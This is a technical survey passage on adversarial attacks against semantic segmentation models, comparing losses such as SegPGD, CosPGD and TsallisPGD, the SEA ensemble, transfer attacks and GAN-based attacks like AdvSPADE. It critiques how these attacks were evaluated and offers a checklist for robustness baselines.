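SegPGD deals with this by changing the weights over time. If $P^T$ is the set of correct pixels, $P^F$ the set of wrong ones and $L_i$ the cross-entropy at pixel $i$, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

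$$L = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{HW}\sum_{i\in P^T} L_i + \frac{\lambda(t)}{HW}\sum_{i\in P^F} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

The first step ignores wrong pixels. By the last step, $\lambda$ is close to ½, so correct and wrong pixels count almost equally, as in plain PGD. In the two-pixel example, the wrong pixel regains the larger influence once $0.99\lambda > 0.10(1-\lambda)$, at $\lambda \approx 0.09$, or after only 18% of the steps. Gu and colleagues kept this linear schedule because the two curved schedules they tried worked about equally well and constant weights worked worse.

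Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that SegPGD uses only whether a pixel is right or wrong and ignores how confident the model is. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct answer, which is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{Cos}} = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}\, L_{CE}$$

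The weight falls smoothly as a pixel's prediction moves away from the true class, from close to 1 when the prediction is confidently correct to close to 0 when it is confidently wrong. A targeted attack instead weights each pixel by one minus its similarity to the target, so pixels far from the target count most. The method also works on tasks where a prediction isn't simply right or wrong, such as estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

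Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested a masked cross-entropy, which counts only correct pixels, and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a bounded measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. The gradient of the JS divergence for the true class has size

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y(1-p_y)\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

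which goes to zero as $p_y$ does. In image classification this would be a bad property, since a model that starts out confidently wrong about the attacker's target would give no gradient to follow. In segmentation it lets the attack move on from finished pixels without dropping them abruptly.

TsallisPGD makes the weighting adjustable. Its loss has a parameter $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

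As $q$ approaches 1, this loss becomes cross-entropy. For smaller $q$, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{1-q}$, which is tiny for pixels that the model confidently misclassifies. Matyasko and colleagues show that the gradient peaks near $p_y = (1-q)/(2-q)$, so $q=-2$ concentrates the attack on pixels with a true-class probability of around 0.75. No fixed $q$ was best everywhere, so they tried six schedules on validation images and chose one that raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack.

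The table applies these losses to the two example pixels. The calculations hold the SegPGD and CosPGD weights constant within a step and use two classes for CosPGD and 100 steps for SegPGD. Only the relative values within a row matter, because PGD discards the overall size of the gradient.

| Loss | Wrong pixel, $p_y=0.01$ | Correct pixel, $p_y=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
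| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, step 51 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| SegPGD, last step | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| CosPGD | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| JS divergence | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| TsallisPGD, start ($q=-2$) | 0.000001 | 0.073 |
| TsallisPGD, halfway ($q=-0.5$) | 0.001 | 0.085 |
| TsallisPGD, end ($q=1$) | 0.99 | 0.10 |

In TsallisPGD the wrong pixel regains the larger influence only after about 83% of the steps.

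EroSeg, the attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, also chooses pixels by confidence, but it starts with the uncertain ones. Its designers had found that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 achieves very little. Pixels near object boundaries flip more easily, and they expected the errors to spread from there because a segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it. EroSeg counts a pixel only if the model has it right with a confidence below a threshold

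$$\tau_t = 1-(1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\ \beta = 0.8$$

and gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. The threshold is already 0.91 at $t=1$ and above 0.99 at $t=5$, so after a few steps the method is close to a masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. That suits its purpose, which is to make adversarial examples quickly for adversarial training.

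EroSeg did better than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and the newer RP-PGD at every length from 3 to 50 steps, and brought mIoU below 5% by the seventh step. The comparison used a budget of 8/255, at which almost any attack defeats ordinary models. In Gu and colleagues' tests, ten steps of plain PGD reduced an ordinary PSPNet's mIoU to 5.2%. EroSeg may well be the better choice for short attacks, but nobody has compared it with the longer attacks that a robustness evaluation needs.

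### How much the loss matters

The fairest comparison of these losses comes from Matyasko and colleagues, who optimised each with 300 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size when progress stalls. The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU for an ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes and for a UPerNet, a more recent architecture, that Croce and colleagues had trained adversarially on PASCAL VOC. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

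| Loss | Ordinary PSPNet, 0.25/255 | Adversarially trained UPerNet, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3% / 68.6% | 92.7% / 75.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 22.1% / 12.9% | 53.1% / 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 14.1% / 9.2% | 35.9% / 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 7.9% / 5.8% | 34.6% / 12.6% |
| JS divergence | 9.0% / 6.5% | 38.4% / 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 6.5% / 5.0% | 31.5% / 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 7.2% / 5.6% | 30.7% / 9.7% |

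Replacing the cross-entropy loss makes a large difference on both models, though the choice of replacement matters less. TsallisPGD had the best average rank over 21 combinations of model and budget, but it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.8 points further than the best rival did.

The optimiser can matter as much as the loss. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD beats SegPGD by a significant margin, and the robustness benchmark suite *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) calls it the state of the art. Croce and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests on the same UPerNet at 12/255, accuracy was 56.6% under CosPGD and 45.3% under SegPGD, compared with 34.6% and 35.9% in the table above. They had reimplemented both attacks and run them with a fixed step size, and they describe CosPGD's weights with a sigmoid in place of the softmax. It isn't clear how much each of these differences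 contributed. Readers can't judge how strong a baseline was from the attack's name alone, and the 22-point gap between the two CosPGD results is larger than many of the improvements that attack papers report.

### The smallest perturbation that works

ALMAProx, Rony and colleagues' attack, has no fixed budget. It looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i} \ne y_i \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

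The attack sets one constraint per pixel, so a full Cityscapes photograph has more than two million. It measures each constraint as the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The result is negative once the pixel is misclassified. Each pixel also has its own penalty, which can rise while the pixel is classified correctly and fall once it isn't. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the penalties, then a proximal step that shrinks the largest changes in the perturbation and keeps the image valid. Because a few pixels that are hard to misclassify could make the whole perturbation larger, the attack gradually drops the hardest 1%, which matches its requirement that 99% of pixels be misclassified.

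On Cityscapes, the average perturbation was smaller than 1/255 for every model that Rony and colleagues tested, including DDC-AT, a 2021 model whose training was meant to make it robust. In one photograph, changes of at most 0.53/255 made the model misclassify over 99% of the pixels. These results show how sensitive the models are, but an 8-bit image file can't store changes that small, so an attacker who has to save the picture in an ordinary file would need somewhat larger perturbations.

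ALMAProx is less reliable on robust models. Croce and colleagues ran it on 160 PASCAL VOC images against their adversarially trained UPerNet. With perturbations of up to 32/255, it failed to reach the 99% criterion on 77% of the images. APGD with masked cross-entropy reached it on all of them, in 300 steps instead of 500. Testing with ALMAProx alone would have badly overestimated that model's robustness.

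### Several attacks at once

Croce and colleagues' Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs an attack with each of three losses and keeps the worst result for the model. Two of the losses, JS divergence and masked cross-entropy, are effective at different perturbation budgets. On the adversarially trained UPerNet, JS reduced accuracy slightly more than masked cross-entropy at 4/255 (to 88.7%, compared with 89.2%) but clearly less at 12/255 (to 38.6%, compared with 31.5%). They guess that many pixels stay close to the decision boundary at small budgets, so misclassified pixels can become correct again when masked cross-entropy ignores them.

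The third loss is for mIoU. An attacker can't optimise dataset-level mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on all the images together. But leaving false positives out of the denominator gives an upper bound:

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s}\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

where $N_s$ is the number of pixels whose true class is $s$. The right-hand side is a sum over correct pixels, each weighted by $1/N_s$, and that can be split by image. SEA's balanced loss is therefore masked cross-entropy with each pixel divided by the frequency of its class in the training data. If road covers a hundred times as many pixels as pedestrians, each pedestrian pixel counts a hundred times as much.

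The balanced loss matters for anyone who reports mIoU, but Matyasko and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Both they and Croce and colleagues tested the same three adversarially trained models at three budgets each, and the balanced loss reached a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of those nine cases. On the UPerNet at 12/255, the balanced loss reached 6.7% and TsallisPGD reached 9.7%. These results come from separate papers, but the two papers' results for the masked and JS losses on that model agree to within about 0.2 points.

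The attack runs APGD for 300 steps on each loss. The first 90 steps allow twice the intended budget, the next 90 allow one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the intended budget. Croce and colleagues introduced this schedule because the attack sometimes got stuck at the intended budget even though larger budgets worked. The schedule beat both a single 300-step run at constant budget and three random restarts of 100 steps in almost every case.

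To find the worst case for pixel accuracy, the tester simply keeps the most damaging attack for each image. For dataset-level mIoU, SEA starts with the attack that gives the lowest score. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the dataset's mIoU. The result usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds. On the UPerNet at 8/255, the three attacks individually reduced mIoU to 38.4%, 40.6% and 41.3%, and the combination reduced it to 34.6%.

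### What happened to the robust models

DDC-AT illustrates how a model can look less robust when tested with stronger attacks. The table lists its mIoU on PASCAL VOC at 8/255, in order of increasing attack strength. The PGD results come from Gu and colleagues, and the rest come from Croce and colleagues.

| Attack | Steps | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.9% |
| PGD | 10 | 28.5% |
| PGD | 20 | 19.0% |
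| PGD | 100 | 10.5% |
| CosPGD | 300 | 3.2% |
| SegPGD | 300 | 1.3% |
| SEA | 3 × 300 | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2/255, SegPGD had already cut the model's pixel accuracy from 92.8% to 3.9%. Croce and colleagues therefore give SEA too much credit when they present it as revealing the weakness of a model that still appears robust under SegPGD at that budget. Most of the drop came from running more steps with a suitable loss.

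SEA makes more difference on models with some real robustness. On the adversarially trained UPerNet at 12/255, it lowered accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD. Even there, over half of the gap disappears when SegPGD uses the better optimiser, as in Matyasko and colleagues' tests.

The claim that segmentation models are inherently robust mostly fails against an attacker who has the model's weights. An ordinary UPerNet on PASCAL VOC fell from 77.2% mIoU to 0.6% under SEA at 1/255. The apparent robustness in early studies reflected the extra work needed to attack segmentation models. That work is feasible but not trivial. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory to compute gradients for one full-size Cityscapes image with one of their models, and they estimate tens or even hundreds of seconds per image for larger models. The segmentation models that do withstand these attacks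 are robust because of adversarial training.

### Without access to the target

The claim about transfer has held up better. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why perturbations transfer worse between segmentation models than between classifiers. First, a segmentation model uses context to repair local errors, so a motorcycle under a rider is harder to hide than a motorcycle alone. Second, architectures differ in how much context they use and which parts of the image they rely on, so a perturbation fitted to one model may not disrupt what another depends on. Their attack succeeded more often when they removed the background from the images, which supports the first reason.

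SegTrans therefore never shows the surrogate the whole picture. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle from each and blacks out the rest. Each attack step uses five such partial images. With $m_j$ as the $j$-th mask and $g$ as the surrogate, the attacker raises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L_{CE}\big(g((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\, y\big)$$

so that the perturbation has to work without the full context. Song, Zhou and colleagues define success as the fall in mIoU in percentage points. With one surrogate and a DeepLabV3+ as the target on PASCAL VOC, the fall was 62.6 points for SegTrans, 41.3 for SegPGD, 37.9 for PGD and 49.9 for EBAD, which combines several surrogates.

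The reported image distortion figures imply that SegTrans changed pixel values by about 7.5 steps on average (root mean square) out of an allowed 8, while PGD changed them by only about 3.3. Some of SegTrans's advantage over PGD may therefore come from using more of the allowed perturbation.

The paper also concludes that the choice of surrogate has little effect, but its own results contradict this. Segmentation models build on a backbone, a network that extracts image features and usually comes from image classification. The table shows the mIoU PSPNet kept on PASCAL VOC when the surrogate was an FCN, the type of network Long and colleagues introduced.

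| Surrogate's backbone | PSPNet with MobileNet | PSPNet with ResNet50 | PSPNet with ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.6% | 71.5% | 78.0% |
| MobileNet | 0.9% | 28.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| ResNet101 | 19.3% | 9.0% | 1.1% |

When the surrogate and target models have the same backbone, the transfer attack does nearly as much damage as an attack with full access to the target. Many deployed models use a public backbone, so an attacker who guesses it correctly may not need the weights. If the backbones differ, the target can keep more than half of its mIoU.

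Attacks transfer much less well to adversarially trained models. Croce and colleagues made perturbations at 8/255 on an ordinary model and used them to attack a robust model of the same architecture on ADE20K. The robust model's pixel accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.6%. It fell to 63.1% when the perturbations were made on an adversarially trained surrogate, and to 33.3% under SEA with full access to the robust model.

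*A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2024) proposes deriving the perturbation from an image-generation model, so an attacker may not need a segmentation model as the surrogate.

Attacks on promptable models such as Segment Anything need a different measure of success. The user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns the object's outline without a class, so an attack can't change the label. *DarkSAM* (2024) presents an attack meant to stop Segment Anything from segmenting any object. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes an attack on SAM 2, the successor to Segment Anything, using a universal perturbation meant to work across prompts. A tester can measure the overlap between the returned outline and the true one over many prompts, including some the attacker didn't use.

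### A checklist for the baseline

1. Give the baseline the same goal as the realistic attack. SEA tries to make every pixel wrong, so it is the wrong comparison for an attack that erases pedestrians. For that, use a targeted loss such as the targeted form of CosPGD, and score both attacks with the same measure.
2. Test several budgets. Ordinary models need small ones, from 0.25/255 to 2/255, because at 8/255 nearly every attack reaches zero. For adversarially trained models, 4/255 to 12/255 is more informative.
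3. Use at least two losses, such as masked cross-entropy and JS divergence, and add the balanced loss if the score is mIoU. Plain cross-entropy is useful only for comparison with older papers.
4. Run 300 steps per loss with an optimiser that adapts its step size. Going from 50 to 300 steps helped SEA substantially, while going from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points. Check that the curve has also flattened for the model under test.
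5. Spend spare computing time on a larger starting budget before random restarts. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation of SEA's scores was at most 0.4 points.
6. Report the worst case over all attacks, chosen image by image, along with the result of each attack.
7. Check that the gradients are usable. Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows. If it doesn't, the model may be hiding its gradients, and SEA can then overestimate robustness because it has no black-box attack. Add a transfer attack from a surrogate with the same backbone.
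8. State the optimiser, step size, number of steps and any excluded pixels, so that others can tell how strong the baseline was.

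## Generating adversarial scenes with a conditional GAN

Unlike the baseline attacks, which all start from a photograph, AdvSPADE (Shen et al., 2019) starts from a label map. It trains a conditional GAN to produce scenes that people see as matching the map but that the target model segments wrongly. Shen and colleagues report a success rate up to 41 percentage points above that of PGD and other norm-bounded attacks. The method works, but its lead is much smaller against a stronger baseline.

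Bibliographies also list the 2019 paper as *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation*, and in 2020 the group published a workshop version, *Fooling Semantic Segmentation in One Step via Manipulating Nuisance Factors*. The versions share a method and their main results, so they count as one experiment, but the workshop version adds baselines that change how the results look.

### From a label map to a photograph

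AdvSPADE builds on SPADE, a generator that Park, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (2019). Nearly all good image generators need normalisation layers, which rescale the values in each channel of a network to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but these layers tend to erase the information in the label map. Park, Liu and colleagues designed SPADE to fix this.

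Suppose the whole label map is grass, and a convolution turns "grass" into the value 3 at every position. Normalisation over the image subtracts the mean, which is also 3, and leaves zeros. A map that is all sky might give 7 everywhere, but it also becomes all zeros after normalisation, so the next layer receives the same input for sky as for grass. Real label maps consist mostly of large uniform regions, so they lose information in the same way. Park and colleagues gave two different single-class maps to pix2pixHD, the leading generator at the time, and it produced identical images.

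SPADE lets the label map back in after the normalisation. If $h_{c,ij}$ is the value in channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, the layer outputs

$$\gamma_{c,ij}(y)\,\frac{h_{c,ij}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\beta_{c,ij}(y)$$

A small network with two convolutional layers computes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the label map $y$. This network contains no normalisation, so it preserves the class information. Every normalisation layer in the generator gets its scale and shift this way, using a copy of the label map shrunk to that layer's resolution.

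The name "spatially-adaptive" slightly overstates how much SPADE's normalization varies across an image. *Rethinking Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (2020) observes that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ differ between classes but are uniform within a class, and suggests that SPADE works mainly because it is given the class at each position. Two layers of 3 × 3 convolutions cover only two positions in each direction, so the values can vary within a class only near a boundary. This boundary information seems to help somewhat. When Park and colleagues shrank the convolutions to 1 × 1, which removes all context, their quality score on Cityscapes fell from 62.3% to 59.9%.

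The label map fixes what each region is. The region's colour, lighting and texture depend on the generator's weights and on a noise vector $z$. If an encoder network computes $z$ from a real photograph, the generated scene takes on that photograph's general style. Shen and colleagues call colour, lighting and texture nuisance factors, and an attacker can vary them widely without moving any objects.

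### Training the generator to attack

A training step of AdvSPADE runs as follows.

1. The encoder $E$ reads a photograph $x$ and outputs a mean and a variance, from which the method draws the noise vector $z$.
2. The generator $G$ turns $z$ and the photograph's label map $y$ into a new image.
3. Three discriminators $D_1, D_2, D_3$, which work at different image scales, each receive the image together with the label map and judge whether the image is real.
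4. The target segmentation model $S$, whose weights stay frozen, segments the generated image. A loss compares its output with $y$.
5. The gradients of all the losses flow back to $G$ and $E$. The discriminators update in the opposite direction, as in any GAN.

The full objective is

$$\min_{G,E}\;\Big(\max_{D_1,D_2,D_3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}L_{GAN}(G,D_k)\Big)+\lambda_0\sum_{k=1}^{3}L_{FM}(G,D_k)+\lambda_1L_{VGG}(G)+\lambda_2L_{KLD}(E)+\lambda_3L_{ATK}(S,G)$$

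where the $\lambda$s are weights.

| Term | What it compares | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{GAN}$ | The discriminators' verdicts on real and generated images | Realism, and a match with the label map |
| $L_{FM}$ (feature matching) | The discriminators' internal features for the generated image and the real photograph | Stable training |
| $L_{VGG}$ (perceptual loss) | The features that VGG, a pretrained image classifier, computes for the same two images | Plausible content and texture |
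| $L_{KLD}$ | The encoder's output distribution and a standard Gaussian | Noise vectors that a user can also draw at random |
| $L_{ATK}$ | The target model's output and the label map | Segmentation errors |

Only the last term is new. Park and colleagues use the others to train SPADE with an encoder, and their ablation shows roughly how much the realism terms contribute. Without the perceptual loss, their score fell from 62.3% to 57.4% on Cityscapes and from 35.2% to 24.7% on COCO-Stuff, a large and varied dataset with 182 classes. Removing feature matching lowered the scores by only 0.1 points on Cityscapes and 2 points on COCO-Stuff.

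The attack term is

$$L_{ATK}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\log f\big(S(G(z|y)),\,y\big)$$

where $f$ is the Dice loss, in its simplest form one minus the Dice score. (Shen and colleagues cite a generalised version made for images in which some classes cover very few pixels.) In that simplest form, the term is 2.3 when the target model has a Dice score of 0.9, 0.69 at a score of 0.5, and 0.11 at a score of 0.1. Its slope with respect to the Dice score falls from 10 to 2 to 1.1 over the same range. The generator therefore gets the strongest push while the target still segments well, and the term can never go below zero. Cross-entropy would behave differently, because an attacker can raise it without limit by making the target more and more confidently wrong, and in a weighted sum that could drown out the realism terms. This is probably a good reason to use Dice here.

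The discriminators receive the label map along with the image, so they should classify an image as fake if it shows a wall where the map has road. The attack term uses the same map as the correct answer. No term in the objective measures whether a person would still think the image matches the map, so that needs a separate check.

SPADE seems to matter for the attack. Shen and colleagues report that a naive conditional GAN gave worse images and a low success rate. Park and colleagues' ablation is also suggestive, since an improved pix2pixHD scored 57.1% on Cityscapes when every layer received the label map as an extra input and 62.2% with SPADE layers. If a generator loses information from the label map, its images don't match the map, and a tester can't learn anything about the target from errors on those images.

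Park and colleagues judged realism partly by running a good segmentation model on the generated images, reasoning that it should recover the label map if the images are realistic. For Cityscapes they used DRN-D-105, the same model that AdvSPADE attacks. Shen and colleagues' attack aims to lower mIoU, which Park and colleagues' test would count as a sign of poor realism, so Shen and colleagues have to establish realism by other means.

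### Results on the two datasets

Shen and colleagues attacked DRN-D-105 on Cityscapes and a UPerNet on ADE20K. They ran FGSM and PGD with a budget of 8/255 on both real photographs and images from an ordinary SPADE generator. They measured success rates using the 95% wrong-pixel criterion.

| Attack | Cityscapes: success / mIoU / FID | ADE20K: success / mIoU / FID |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, real photographs | 0% / 0.196 / – | 2.6% / 0.178 / – |
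| FGSM, SPADE images | 0% / 0.152 / 82.1 | 2.6% / 0.152 / 60.6 |
| PGD, real photographs | 22.2% / 0.036 / – | 11.5% / 0.070 / – |
| PGD, SPADE images | 43.4% / 0.022 / 69.2 | 24.2% / 0.020 / 62.3 |
| AdvSPADE | 84.4% / 0.010 / 67.3 | 57.7% / 0.011 / 53.5 |

AdvSPADE has the highest success rate and the lowest mIoU on both datasets. PGD also does better on SPADE images than on real ones, perhaps because the model already makes more mistakes on them. Park and colleagues found that DRN-D-105 got about 18% of the pixels wrong on their generated Cityscapes images without any attack, so any attack on generated images starts closer to 95%.

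On Cityscapes, ordinary SPADE has an FID of 62.9 in Shen and colleagues' tests, and adding the attack term worsens it by about 4 points. On ADE20K the FID rises much more, from 33.9 to 53.5, but shorter training may account for part of that gap. The 33.9 is exactly the value that Park and colleagues published, and Shen and colleagues trained their own generator for only half as many epochs.

Shen and colleagues also compare AdvSPADE with two older generators, pix2pixHD (95.0 on Cityscapes) and CRN (104.7), and again the values match those Park and colleagues published. But for SPADE on Cityscapes, Park and colleagues measured 71.8 and Shen and colleagues measured 62.9. This 9-point difference between two runs of the same kind of generator is twice the effect of the attack term. It makes AdvSPADE's lead over pix2pixHD and CRN less certain, though comparisons within Shen and colleagues' own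 tests are still usable.

FID also doesn't show what kind of change fools the model. Shen and colleagues attribute the errors to colour, lighting and texture, and their example images do show such changes, including to the colour of a bed. But the objective doesn't prevent the generator from also adding a faint noise-like pattern, much like the one PGD computes. PGD at 8/255 raised the FID of ordinary SPADE images by only 6 points on Cityscapes, so AdvSPADE's 4-point increase doesn't rule out such a pattern. A tester could check by blurring the images slightly or re-saving them as JPEGs. If the errors disappear, they came mostly from an ordinary perturbation rather than from realistic changes to the scene.

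### Other ways to attack through a generator

Song and colleagues' original method for classifiers has two stages. They first train a conditional GAN without any attack term. Then they freeze it and search its noise vector $z$ for an image that fools the classifier, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\,|\,g(z,y_{\text{source}}))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}-\lambda_2\log c(y_{\text{source}}\,|\,g(z,y_{\text{source}}))$$

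The first part makes the attacked classifier $f$ predict the wrong class. The second keeps all $m$ components of $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, because otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third favors images that a second classifier $c$, trained along with the GAN, still assigns to the right class.

Shen and colleagues adapted this method to segmentation with a SPADE generator and a noise vector $z$ of 256 numbers. The attack took 35 seconds per image, never met the 95% criterion, and reduced the target model's mIoU only to 0.461, compared with 0.010 for AdvSPADE. Its effect was even smaller than 0.461 suggests, since unattacked SPADE images already scored only about 0.62 in Park and colleagues' tests. The attack is probably weak because $z$ sets the style of the whole image. Searching over 256 numbers that all act globally can make a single digit ambiguous, but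 is unlikely to cause errors in every region of a street scene. AdvSPADE can change all of the generator's weights, of which there are 96 million in Park and colleagues' standard generator.

AdvGAN is a different kind of generator attack. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to read a real image $x$ and output a perturbation $G(x)$, which the attacker adds to the image. Its loss has three parts,

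$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\max(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c)$$

for fooling the target, fooling a discriminator, and keeping the perturbation's size below about $c$. After training, the attacker needs neither the target model nor any gradients, an arrangement that Xiao and colleagues call semi-white-box. The same is true of AdvSPADE.

The discriminator's realism term didn't weaken AdvGAN's attack on handwritten digits, which succeeded on 98.3% of images with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. It is unclear whether this carries over to street scenes.

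Shen and colleagues adapted AdvGAN to Cityscapes with a budget of 8/255. At the suggested settings, it left mIoU at 0.264 and had a success rate of 0%. With a hundred times the weight on the attack term, mIoU dropped to 0.055 and success rose to 7.8%. They describe GAN-based attacks as even less effective than traditional norm-bounded ones. This is true of PGD, but AdvGAN with the higher weight lowered mIoU far more than FGSM did on real photographs (0.196), and took less than half the time. They tried only these two weights, so a better-tuned AdvGAN might have been more effective.

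Poursaeed and colleagues developed a third approach, which leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts its internal values for each image. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, began with image classifiers and StyleGAN, a generator that takes two kinds of input at every layer. Style variables $s$ control things like viewpoint, furniture and colour, and noise variables $\eta$ control fine random detail. The attack repeats

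$$s^{t+1}=s^t-\alpha\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_{s}\,J\big(F(g(s^t,\eta^t)),\,c\big)\Big)$$

with a similar step for $\eta$, until the classifier $F$ gives the wrong answer. Here $g$ is the generator, $J$ the classifier's loss and $c$ the class that $F$ considers least likely. It usually takes 2 to 10 steps.

The tester can choose which of the 18 layers to change. Changes to the first six affect the composition of the scene, and changes to the last six mostly affect details such as colour. This control helps the tester find out what kind of change the model can't handle. It doesn't carry over directly to segmentation, though. Poursaeed and colleagues mention that coarse style changes can alter poses and even insert or remove objects. If a change removes a chair from a bedroom, the class label "bedroom" is still correct, but the original label map is not.

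For segmentation they therefore switched to SPADE, which takes the label map as input, and perturbed the scale and shift values directly:

$$\gamma^{t+1}=\gamma^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_{\gamma}\,L\big(S(G(\gamma^t,\beta^t)),\,y\big)\Big),\qquad \alpha=0.001$$

and likewise for $\beta$, at all layers at once. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, attacked DeepLab-v2 on COCO-Stuff this way. Pixel accuracy fell from 67.9% to 2.7% after ten steps, by which time no value of $\gamma$ or $\beta$ had moved by more than 0.01. On average, over 97% of the pixels were wrong, so many of these images would probably pass Shen and colleagues' 95% criterion. The starting accuracy of 67.9% equals the one Park and colleagues reported for unattacked SPADE images on this dataset, which suggests that the "clean" images were generated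 too.

The attack has so much effect because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have a separate value for every channel and position. In an ordinary SPADE image they are nearly uniform across a region, but the attacker can change them position by position. It doesn't matter much which of the two the attacker changes. Poursaeed and colleagues describe the resulting changes as barely perceptible fine details, so in segmentation their method behaves more like a perturbation passed through the generator than a restyling of the scene. However, they report large pixel distances and saw no high-frequency noise in the images. Their human-rater study covered only the images made for classifiers.

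| Method | What the attacker changes | Work per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, adapted | 256 noise values for each image | 35 s | Cityscapes mIoU 0.461 |
| AdvGAN, adapted | Weights of a perturbation generator, once | 0.2 s | Cityscapes mIoU 0.264 or 0.055 |
| AdvSPADE | Weights of a scene generator, once | 0.25 s | Cityscapes mIoU 0.010 |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each image | 10 gradient steps | COCO-Stuff pixel accuracy 2.7% |

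Poursaeed and colleagues call their method the first unrestricted attack on segmentation, but AdvSPADE dates from the same year, so both groups have a claim to being first. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same dataset and model.

### Where the 41 points come from

AdvSPADE's 84.4% is 41 points higher than the 43.4% that PGD reached on ordinary SPADE images of Cityscapes. Three choices made this difference large.

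One reason AdvSPADE's success rate is 41 points higher than PGD's is the 95% threshold. The two attacks reduce mIoU to 0.010 and 0.022, and a model at either level is useless. Their image quality is also similar, with FIDs of 67.3 and 69.2. AdvSPADE is better at corrupting the last large regions that PGD leaves partly intact, and the threshold turns this into a large gap in success rate. The pattern is the same on ADE20K, where the success rates differ by 33.5 points and the mIoUs are 0.011 and 0.020.

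PGD also ran for very few steps. Shen and colleagues tied the number of steps to the budget, which gives 10 steps at 8/255 and one step at 0.25/255 in the 2019 paper. The workshop version gives the number as 12. In tests by Gu and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD did far more damage than 10.

Finally, AdvSPADE's generator trained against the target for many epochs with a Dice loss, which is designed for segmentation, while PGD used no such loss. The comparison can't separate the benefit of generating scenes from the benefit of a better loss and more computation.

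The workshop version partly corrects this by adding DAG with 200 steps and PGD with 300 steps at 8/255. The PGD attack uses the Houdini loss, a differentiable stand-in for measures such as IoU.

| Attack on DRN-D-105, Cityscapes | Success | mIoU | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, real photographs, 12 steps | 22.2% | 0.036 | 30 s |
| PGD, SPADE images, 12 steps | 43.4% | 0.022 | 31 s |
| DAG, up to 200 steps | 73.8% | 0.014 | 30 s |
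| PGD with Houdini loss, 300 steps | 80.4% | 0.013 | 40 s |
| AdvSPADE | 84.4% | 0.010 | 0.25 s |

AdvSPADE's lead shrinks from 41 points to 4. If the test used all 500 validation images, 4 points is 20 images, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of results were independent. The Houdini attack also apparently ran on real photographs. PGD did about twice as well on SPADE images as on real ones, so a Houdini attack on SPADE images might well have beaten AdvSPADE. The workshop version still claims an improvement of up to 41%, though a table a few pages later undercuts that claim.

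Its main argument is now speed, and Shen and colleagues present AdvSPADE as the first method that can attack segmentation models online, over 100 times faster than DAG or Houdini. These ratios follow from the table, but the PGD time seems too long for the stated number of steps. Houdini's 300 steps took 40 seconds, or 0.13 seconds each. At that pace, PGD's 12 steps would take under 2 seconds, not 30, so either the timing is wrong or PGD ran for many more steps than stated.

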